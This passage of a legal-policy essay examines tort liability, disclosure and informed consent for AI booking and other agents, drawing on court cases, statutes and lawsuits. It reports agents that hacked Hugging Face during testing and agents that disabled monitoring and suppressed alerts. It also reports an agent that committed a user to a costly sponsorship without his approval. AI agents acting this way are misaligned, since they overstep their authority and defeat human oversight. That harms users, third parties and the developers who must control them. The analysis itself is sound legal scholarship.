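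Herbosch is more confident that foreseeability will rarely be an obstacle. He reasons that current systems perform specific tasks whose typical errors are easy to list, such as a wrong diagnosis or a car crash. This was more convincing in 2025 than it is for the general-purpose agents of late 2026. On the other hand, publicity has made some strange behaviour easier to foresee. IMDA's paper appeared in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A developer would now find it harder to call hacking by an agent unimaginable. (A company's own published failures can also serve as evidence of what it knew.)

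Third parties may have trouble even earlier, in showing that the developer owed them a duty of care. Singapore law requires a sufficiently close relationship between the two sides, and IMDA's group worried that a duty to everyone whose files an agent might expose would amount to a duty to the whole world.

### Proving what went wrong

A claimant rarely has access to the code, training data or internal tests that would show a breach. Even with access, she would need experts to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the travel company's instructions, a payment tool or her own request. The agent may have written out its reasoning, but IMDA warns that such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

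A claim can fail on causation even when the breach is obvious. Civil courts generally require the claimant to show that the breach more likely than not caused the loss. In the earlier example, the missing confirmation step would have halved the number of errors. If the customer can show only that she lost $500 and that the step prevents half of all such losses, the chance that it would have prevented hers is exactly 50%, which is not enough. Her claim fails, even though the developer was careless under the Hand formula.

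Her claim could still succeed if there are records of the individual booking. If they show that the agent bought a ticket for Tuesday instead of Thursday, a confirmation screen would very probably have revealed the mistake. Herbosch argues that developers and deployers should keep such records as part of their duty of care. He also suggests extending the "loss of chance" doctrine, under which a court compensates a claimant for the chance that the defendant's carelessness took away. Courts now apply that doctrine mainly to medical malpractice. If they extended it to her case, she would receive $250.

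### The economic loss rule

The booking example has a more basic problem, because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from personal injury or property damage. Herbosch says courts apply this limit occasionally in negligence cases and consistently in products liability cases. The traveller who ended up in hospital can claim her medical costs, but someone who only paid $500 for the wrong ticket will usually have to rely on her contract or on consumer law.

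Negligence law may therefore do little about many of the most common harms from booking agents. The company also writes the contract, and IMDA's group feared that every firm involved would disclaim responsibility, leaving the user with the whole risk. A third party has no contract to rely on. None of this affects the moral argument in the 2024 paper, since a developer can have a duty to take care with customers' money even where no court would enforce it.

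One exception is negligent misrepresentation, in which a business carelessly gives someone false information for their guidance and they lose money by reasonably relying on it. The Air Canada chatbot case was an example. A developer that published a careless or badly outdated failure rate might therefore give customers a legal claim they would not otherwise have.

### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Because the rule covers people who used the AI, a customer whose agent sends a libellous e-mail can't use that defence either.

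The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the vote, reported no known case of a defendant succeeding with this defence. It mentioned that Air Canada had tried to describe its chatbot as a "separate legal entity", an argument the Canadian tribunal rejected. The bill was therefore largely preventive. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that it would stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system. The final text lets defendants raise other defences and offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, including the plaintiff.

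The law is simple but limited in effect, although Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The traveller with the allergy still has to prove all four elements of negligence. A developer can't plead that the agent acted by itself, but it can plead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. Lawyers will probably try to present the first argument as the second.

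### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

A jury may struggle to decide whether a developer's training methods were reasonable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts look instead for particular safety features. Under this "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer takes reasonable care if it builds in four:

1. Before a high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible, expensive, legally binding or likely to affect a third party, the agent describes its plan and gets the user's confirmation.
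2. When the agent gives advice that people may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. During a long task, the agent checks from time to time that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
4. The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions, permissions and approvals.

Yao applies the standard to a case that *The New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

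Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who accepts a goal from a client and chooses how to achieve it. Heyneman chose the goal of getting into Davos but not the sponsorship. If the agent could agree to such a payment without a spending cap or a confirmation step, Yao would consider holding its developer or deployer liable. Heyneman would bear more of the blame if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to sign contracts.

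The standard has practical advantages. An expert can check whether an agent has a confirmation step without explaining how its model works. Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or incomplete, which would help claimants who now depend on evidence the defendant controls.

But an agent could have all four features and still fail often. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to clicking "confirm", and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a developer might ask for approval at the last second to avoid liability. In Uber's fatal crash, the car alerted its driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. Nobody has yet tested Yao's standard on actual court decisions. The standard also doesn't require developers to publish failure rates, but a performance record would show whether an agent's confirmation steps prevented expensive mistakes.

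### Herbosch's division of responsibility

Herbosch uses economics to ask which rules would give each party the right incentives. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from their agents, even without proof of carelessness. He allows two main exceptions: where a deployer made an informed and voluntary decision to rely on the agent, and where the agent brings society large benefits that its developer can't charge for. In the second case, insurance schemes or public subsidies might cover part of the harm.

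Deployers would still be subject to negligence law, and their duty would grow as they learned more about the agent. If a travel company knew from the performance record that an agent loses allergy notes but used it anyway, more of the responsibility would fall on the company. Publishing the record would therefore move liability from the developer to the deployer, and an injured traveller could still recover damages.

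The rule could tempt deployers not to read the records. Courts could prevent this by treating deployers as if they knew what a reasonable travel company would have found out, as negligence law already does in other settings.

Herbosch thinks existing law needs adjustment more than replacement. In American product liability, the test for a design defect depends on whether a reasonable alternative existed, so it closely resembles negligence despite the law's reputation for being strict. Only a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, leads to liability regardless of care. He therefore suggests treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect. The suggestion is ingenious, but many failures don't come from bad data, and a claimant would have to show that the failure in her case did.

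### The case for strict liability

Negligence law leaves a loss with the victim when everybody has been careful. Suppose the booking agent's developer adds the confirmation step and no other precaution is worth its cost. Of every 40,000 customers, 20 will still lose $500. Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger to third parties.

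Under strict liability, the developer would pay those 20 customers $10,000 in total. It could cover this by charging every customer an extra $0.25 per booking, which spreads the loss across everyone who benefits from the agent. Victims would not have to find out which company in the chain had made a mistake. IMDA's group considered letting victims claim from any of several companies, which would then split the payment.

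Some members compared a rogue agent to the escaping water in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case in which a reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine and the reservoir's owner had to pay without proof of fault. Others objected that agents aren't dangerous in that sense and that their harms could spread far more widely than a flood. Firms facing unlimited liability might stay out of useful markets, and users might become careless if somebody else always paid.

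Careless developers pay more than careful ones under strict liability, contrary to an objection the group heard that it treats them identically. Without the confirmation step, the developer would owe 40 customers $20,000, twice as much as with it. A developer that pays for every accident has a reason to adopt each precaution that costs less than it saves, even if no claimant could prove that leaving it out was careless. The worries about unlimited liability are more serious, and the group suggested compromises that address them: capping the sums, covering only high-risk uses or sales to consumers, or keeping negligence but presuming fault until the company disproves it.

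### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union applies strict liability to defective products and has expressly extended it to software, including AI. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires.

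The directive covers the following losses:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for professional purposes

It would cover the traveller's allergic reaction if a defect in the agent caused it, and a family's loss of holiday photographs that their agent deleted. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer with a $500 ticket for the wrong day would again have to rely on contract or some other national law.

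A court can order a company to disclose relevant information to a claimant, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in negligence cases as well, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

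A company can escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer cannot rely on its own failure to test its agent.

Member states must implement the directive in national law by December 9, 2026. If a country misses that deadline, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to rely on the country's existing law, which its courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

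Publishing a performance record gives a developer little protection under these rules. Companies can't use contracts to exclude their liability to injured people, and according to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

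## Published failures as evidence against the developer

Suppose the booking agent's developer publishes a performance record in September showing that the agent loses one allergy note in every 2,000 rebookings. In November the traveller with the nut allergy eats the wrong meal and goes to hospital. Her lawyer will want to show the jury the record, even though it didn't prevent her injury.

### How a record helps a claimant

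A defendant in a negligence case can argue that nobody could have expected the harm. The record largely removes that argument, because the developer described the same fault in it two months before the injury. The record also shows when the developer knew about the fault, which the plaintiff's lawyer would otherwise have to piece together from e-mails and testimony.

She should have little trouble getting the record into evidence. American courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true, but a party can't use that rule to keep out its own statements. The judge will still ask whether the recorded failures resemble hers. A table of seat errors wouldn't show that the developer knew about lost allergy notes. Breaking failures down by task, which makes a record useful to customers, therefore also makes it more useful as evidence against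 the developer.

The developer's knowledge matters most for punitive damages. In California, a plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, she also has to tie that conduct to a director, officer or managing agent. A published record helps with this, because senior managers would struggle to deny knowing about figures on their company's own website. It doesn't prove malice by itself, because a developer can know about a fault and be working hard to fix it.

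In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was weak, and the available fixes were cheap. A California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. Ford had not disclosed the test results, but claimants can usually obtain such documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material.

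A developer that keeps its failure rates private will probably have to produce them if somebody sues. Publishing them mainly changes who learns about the failures and when. A customer who lost $500 may call a lawyer only after learning that the same thing happened to 44 other people, and the lawyer can read the published record before deciding whether to take the case. So more people may sue, even if the evidence in each case is much the same.

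### Candour as a sign of care

VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, a column about the legal risks facing AI companies, that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." They expect company lawyers to press for less candor, and to respond in court that the companies often spoke about the dangers and took pains to reduce them.

Either argument could persuade a jury, depending on what the developer did between September and November. Suppose it switched off automatic rebooking for anyone with a medical request while it worked on a repair, but this precaution missed the traveller because the airline had coded her request wrongly. The record would then look like part of a careful programme. If engineers had instead proposed a two-day repair in August and managers had postponed it until after the holiday season, the record would help to prove that the company knew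 of the danger and carried on.

The developer's case would also be stronger if the app had warned her about lost requests before she booked, and weaker if complaints had kept arriving after the developer said it had fixed the problem. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. A developer that publishes a failure would be wise to publish how it responded as well.

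### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, so it concerns a developer's experiments more than products that customers were using. But much of the argument is about what OpenAI had said and what it knew.

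The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is an interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Neither ground requires the state to prove the four elements of negligence, but what a defendant knew can still be crucial. When California cities and counties brought a nuisance case against makers of lead paint, which settled for $305 million in 2019, they had to prove that the companies had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing of the hazard.

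California alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It uses OpenAI's past statements in two ways:

- OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which suggests that it understood the danger.
- OpenAI had also assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. California alleges that these assurances were misleading, because the company broke its own policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

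A true warning can prove that a company knew of a risk even if the warning deceived no one. A company can violate the Unfair Competition Law by giving an assurance it believed, because a "fraudulent" practice under that law only has to be likely to deceive the public. OpenAI would be in a better position if it had published the warnings without making claims about how well it was managing the risk.

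The state also relies on more recent disclosures. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI research report which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Both are relevant to whether the danger continues, though neither can show what OpenAI knew in July. Continuing danger matters because California wants a court to control what the company does next.

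California alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state contrasts this with the 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers count the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly a third of them, but the numbers may not be comparable because "lost control" could cover anything from a brief lapse to a serious intrusion. California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

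One allegation is that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. Ignoring them would be close to recklessness, while missing them would be ordinary carelessness. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If so, the company didn't know about the attack while it was happening, but the delay supports the state's complaint about poor monitoring.

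OpenAI answered that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), it said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for disclosing further cases. OpenAI presents this openness as evidence of care, while California uses some of what it disclosed as evidence of danger. A judge could accept both points. The comparison with other laboratories is a weaker defence, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

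The state is asking for court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It isn't asking for punitive damages, so the case won't decide whether a developer's disclosures can support them.

The size of the penalty will depend on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But courts can count misleading communications instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. If a court did the same here, OpenAI could owe far more for its assurances than for the incidents.

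### Lawsuits by nonprofit groups

A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack seven weeks before California did. LASST also sued under the Unfair Competition Law, arguing that OpenAI acted unlawfully by violating the state's computer-crime statute, which applies to people who knowingly access a system without permission. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

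Reports of earlier escapes could help to prove this. An officer who has read five such reports knows that a sixth escape is possible, but a court may require the officer to have known that agents were breaking into somebody's computers at the time.

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI has at least one promising line of attack, which is to dispute that LASST lost money or property. The agents hacked another company, so LASST has to show a loss of its own, and says it diverted staff and resources to deal with the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar diversion of resources by a doctors' association as a loss, on condition that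 the spending wasn't preparation for the lawsuit.

In November four other groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, brought a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on the defendants' own warnings, including Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things will go very badly.

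Such forecasts are weaker evidence than a performance record would be. A prediction that AI may destroy civilisation doesn't show that a developer knew of a particular fault in a particular product. The groups also cite dozens of more specific incidents, and those will probably matter more if the case reaches trial.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

The November complaint also quotes Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in order to sell shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Anthropic filed the public version on October 26 and amended it in the same week as the complaint.

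Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told investors an agent with deep access to a customer's systems could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. Anthropic also said that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do, and that the law hasn't settled whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else.

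A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its material risks, so Anthropic couldn't keep quiet to avoid helping claimants. If it had, investors might have sued instead. Investors can also sue when a company warns that something "could" happen even though it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim like this against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had discovered a privacy flaw and then repeated its general warnings. A performance record could mislead in the same way if the developer left an old figure online after learning that the new version was worse.

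### When the record itself is deceptive

Federal law bars businesses from making claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A business must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces these rules, doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive anyone.

In 2025 the commission brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that the tool was only 53% accurate on general writing in independent tests, because the underlying model had been trained for academic text. The booking agent's record on simple return flights might support a failure rate of about 0.1%, but the company using it could similarly deceive customers by printing that number on the page where it sells group travel.

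In 2024, Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarised patients' records for hospitals and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support that figure with 95% confidence. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what its metrics meant and how it calculated them. Any developer that publishes a performance record should include the same explanations from the start.

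Vague assurances also carry risk. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs is suing OpenAI under the state's deceptive practices law over alleged misrepresentations about ChatGPT. A developer can avoid misstating its failure rate by not publishing one, but that gives it little protection if its advertisements still describe the agent as safe and reliable.

### What happened when hospitals disclosed their errors

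Hospitals have faced the same choice for decades, and they offer better evidence than AI developers can. Traditionally, a hospital that injured a patient said as little as possible and waited to see whether the patient sued. The University of Michigan's health system began to change this in 2001. Its staff investigated injuries, told patients what had gone wrong, and offered an apology and compensation if the care had been inadequate. If they thought the care had been reasonable, they explained why and defended any lawsuit.

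Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007:

| | Before | After full implementation |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 2.13 | 0.75 |
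| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The average monthly cost of liability also fell by about 59%. However, the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. The university also insured itself and often accepted legal responsibility on behalf of its doctors. A hospital whose doctors each have their own insurer would find it harder to make a single quick offer.

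Later research in Massachusetts was more cautious. Mello and colleagues (2017) followed a similar programme at two academic medical centres and two community hospitals. Only 5% of the events the programme handled led to a claim or lawsuit. About 91% didn't meet the criteria for compensation, and the median payment in the others was $75,000. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) then compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had no programme. Claims and defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes didn't change significantly, and none did worse.

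The Massachusetts comparison is more reliable because it accounts for wider trends. It suggests that hospitals can be honest with injured patients without increasing their legal liability, but not that honesty saves money. Even this is a better result than Studdert and colleagues (2007) expected. They predicted from a simulation that routine disclosure would increase litigation, because most patients injured by careless treatment never sue, and many don't know that they could.

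Most American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, in the hope that doctors will apologise more and patients will sue less. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) examines eight years of malpractice claims from a national insurer that covered about 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who rarely operated, but made no substantial difference for surgeons.

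These results are reasonably consistent. A patient who receives an apology may learn that she has a reason to sue, but the apology gives her no money for the extra care she needs. A good disclosure programme also gives her an explanation and an offer of compensation. The studies can't show which part matters most, but the findings on apology laws make it doubtful that openness alone reduces claims.

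A published failure rate resembles the Michigan programme even less than an apology does. The hospital speaks privately to one person, who usually already knows that something went badly, and it can settle her claim in the same conversation. A developer that publishes a rate speaks to everybody, including lawyers, competitors and customers who hadn't noticed their losses, without telling any individual what happened to her booking or offering her anything. The hospital studies therefore give no good reason to expect a published record to reduce lawsuits.

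A developer could copy the hospitals more closely by contacting each customer whose booking went wrong, explaining the error and paying for the loss. Suppose the average loss was $100 in the invented record of 40,000 bookings and 600 failures. Compensating every affected customer would cost $60,000, or $1.50 per booking. Most of those customers would then have little left to sue about when the developer published the total number of failures.

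### Ways to protect candour

Aviation protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the fine or suspension, unless the case involved a crime or an accident.

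The Aviation Safety Reporting System works partly because NASA, which receives the reports, has no power to punish anyone. A similar system for AI could collect engineers' reports of agents that nearly caused harm. It would help developers learn from failures, but it wouldn't produce the failure rates that customers need. NASA warns that its own reports can't show how often events occur, because people choose whether to send them.

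The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 goes further by limiting what claimants can use in court. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organisation, and an injured patient generally can't obtain that analysis for her lawsuit. She can still get her ordinary medical records. A similar law for AI agents would let the traveller see the log of her rebooking but not the developer's discussion of why the booking agent lost her note. It would encourage frank analysis but keep that analysis confidential.

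Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a safety improvement made after her injury to prove that the defendant was careless or the product defective. Without this rule, a developer might delay a repair for fear that it would look like an admission of fault. The rule doesn't cover repairs made before the injury, and a claimant can still use a later repair to prove that a safer design was feasible if the developer disputes that. California's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims.

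None of these laws protects a record that a developer publishes before an injury. A closer precedent is a law Congress passed in 1998 about the millennium bug, which people feared would make computers fail when the year changed to 2000. Congress wanted companies to tell the public how well prepared they were, so the law generally barred claimants from using such a statement in court to prove that what it said was true. They could still sue over a statement that the company knew was false.

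A similar rule for performance records would leave the traveller free to sue, but she would have to use internal documents and logs to prove what the developer knew. That burden on a claimant with a small loss would be worth imposing only if many developers responded by publishing records they now keep private. Congress had an easier case for its rule in 1998 because the problem had an end date.

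### Bills that trade publication for protection

Some legislators would go beyond evidence rules and limit liability itself. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil lawsuits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use their products to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish a model card describing how it built and tested the system, along with the main instructions that shape the model's behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals the product's known limits and failures, and update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct.

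Lummis argues that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give, and need to know what their tools can do. She also wants developers to face more predictable risks. This arrangement makes most sense where a doctor can check the AI's work before it affects a patient, and less sense for an agent that acts by itself. An injured patient would also have had no part in choosing the tool. The bill would not require an outside check of what the developer publishes, and the developer could list known failures without saying how often they occur.

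In Illinois, Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for the gravest harms, including the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had published its safety protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while avoiding a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that a transparency law shouldn't release companies from accountability. Both bills will lapse when the current sessions end in January 2027 unless legislators pass them first.

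Neither bill would help the booking agent's customers much. A traveller isn't a licensed professional serving a client, and a $500 ticket for the wrong day is far too small a loss to count as a disaster. Developers would have no new reason to publish the ordinary failure rates that the 2024 proposal describes.

The bills would weaken the incentive to pay for precautions against the harms they cover, since a developer that met their terms would owe nothing for ordinary carelessness. The exception for recklessness would preserve some of that incentive. It would also make the published failures relevant as evidence again, because a claimant seeking to defeat the protection would try to prove that the developer knew about a serious fault and left it in place.

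## Informed consent and whether a record can supply it

A traveller may have no legal right to see a booking agent's failure rate, but she has good reason to want it before she pays. The 2024 proposal's third promise is that a performance record lets users like her make informed decisions. The most developed rules about such decisions come from medicine, where informed consent means voluntary agreement by someone who has been told the material risks and understands them.

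Informed consent in medicine has four parts: the doctor discloses the risks and alternatives, the patient understands them, the patient is free to refuse, and the agreement covers a definite procedure. A published record can provide much of the disclosure and help users understand it, but it can't make them free to refuse or determine which actions they have agreed to.

### From battery to Canterbury v. Spence

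Early lawsuits over consent usually concerned the last of these parts. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor*, Justice Abrahamson (1996) mentions a Wisconsin dentist who pulled six of a patient's teeth without her consent. The state's highest court considered this a technical assault in 1922. Lawyers call this kind of act battery, and the patient had only to show that she hadn't agreed to the procedure. Later courts also asked what patients had known about procedures they did agree to.

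The leading American case began in 1959, when Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI typist, had spinal surgery for back pain. His mother asked the surgeon, William Spence, whether the operation was serious, and he replied "not anymore than any other operation." The next day Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and within hours the lower half of his body was paralysed. Nine years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis even if nothing else goes wrong. He thought telling patients this was bad practice because it might frighten them away from surgery they needed.

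In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court ordered a new trial after the trial judge had dismissed the case before it reached the jury. Judge Robinson reasoned that a patient truly consents only if he has had a chance to weigh his options and the risks of each, and that he normally depends on his doctor to explain them.

### How much a doctor has to disclose

By then, most American courts that had considered the question required doctors to disclose whatever doctors customarily disclosed. Robinson doubted that such customs existed, and worried that courts would mistake the absence of a custom for a custom of keeping quiet. He also objected that the rule let doctors decide how much their patients were entitled to know.

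Robinson instead required doctors to disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant in deciding whether to have the treatment. Both the probability and the severity of the harm count, so even a very small chance of death may be material. Doctors needn't disclose every remote risk, or risks that everybody knows about, such as infection. They may also withhold information in an emergency or when the information itself would harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might refuse. American states remain divided between the two standards.

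The choice between the two rules would matter a great deal for AI agents. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for most agents in the AI Agent Index, so a rule based on custom would require them to disclose almost nothing. Robinson's worry about mistaking silence for a custom applies well to this industry. If applied to AI agents, the reasonable-patient test would require a developer to disclose a failure rate whenever it could easily change a user's decision to delegate.

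To win, a patient must prove that the doctor withheld a material risk, that the risk caused an injury, and that disclosure would probably have changed the decision. Robinson asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because an injured patient's own answer is a guess, coloured by hindsight and perhaps bitterness.

Justice Wiggins (2018), in *Alan Andersen v. Sohit Khanna and Iowa Heart Center*, states the last requirement a little more broadly. Under Iowa law, it is enough that a reasonable patient would have rejected the procedure or chosen a different course of treatment. This broader test would help a traveller with a nut allergy whose agent loses one allergy note in 2,000 rebookings. Most people in her position might still use the agent after seeing that figure, but they would phone the airline before they flew.

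### Whether surgeons must disclose their own results

The closest precedent for an AI agent's performance record is a surgeon's experience. Donna Johnson had a growing aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) at the back of her brain. Johnson testified that when she asked her surgeon, Richard Kokemoor, how often he had done the operation she needed, he said "dozens" of times. He had operated on aneurysms in that position twice, and never on a large one. The operation in 1990 left her unable to walk and damaged her sight and speech.

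The trial produced very different estimates of the risk of death or serious impairment:

| Source of the estimate | Risk |
|---|---|
| Kokemoor, speaking to Johnson | 2% |
| Kokemoor's expert witnesses | 5–10% |
| One of the world's best aneurysm surgeons | 10.7% |
| Articles that Kokemoor read before operating | about 15% |
| Johnson's experts, for a surgeon with his experience | 20–30% |

Kokemoor said he had also warned her that her aneurysm's position made the risk higher than 2%, though he couldn't tell her by how much.

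Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that the jury could properly hear about the surgeon's inexperience, other surgeons' results, and the better-equipped Mayo Clinic 90 miles away. Justice Abrahamson gave the example of an operation that paralyses or kills 10% of patients in general but 40% of those whose surgeon is inexperienced. She wrote that it would defy logic to require a doctor to disclose the "almost meaningless" first figure but not the second.

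Kokemoor had argued that he had to disclose the risks of the treatment but not those of the person performing it. He also said that statistics mislead, that jurors would punish him for being less skilled than the masters of his field, and that a duty to discuss better surgeons would have no natural limit. The court answered that when surgeons' success rates differ substantially, choosing between surgeons is choosing between treatments. In response to the last objection, it limited its ruling to the facts of the case and said that other doctors would not always have to provide comparative statistics. Kokemoor's operation was among the hardest in neurosurgery, and he had chosen to explain the risk in numbers that were far too low.

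Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reached the opposite result five years later. Cloma Duttry, who had cancer of the oesophagus, said that when she asked her surgeon about his experience, he told her he did the operation about once a month. Her lawyers had evidence that he had done it nine times in five years. The surgical join leaked and then ruptured, and she needed emergency surgery. Justice Cappy (2001), in *Duttry v. Patterson*, held that a surgeon's experience is irrelevant to informed consent, even if the patient asks about it. He reasoned that Pennsylvania had always limited the doctrine to facts about the operation itself, and that what counts as material shouldn't depend on how many questions a patient asks. A patient whose surgeon was incompetent or lied could sue for negligence or misrepresentation instead.

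Abrahamson is more convincing about what a patient needs to know. A patient faces the risk of an operation by a particular surgeon, and an average across all surgeons may be a poor estimate of it. Cappy's point about inquisitive patients doesn't really favour silence, since doctors could tell every patient a fact that any reasonable patient would want. But he was right that other legal claims can address lies, and a narrow rule is easier for doctors to follow.

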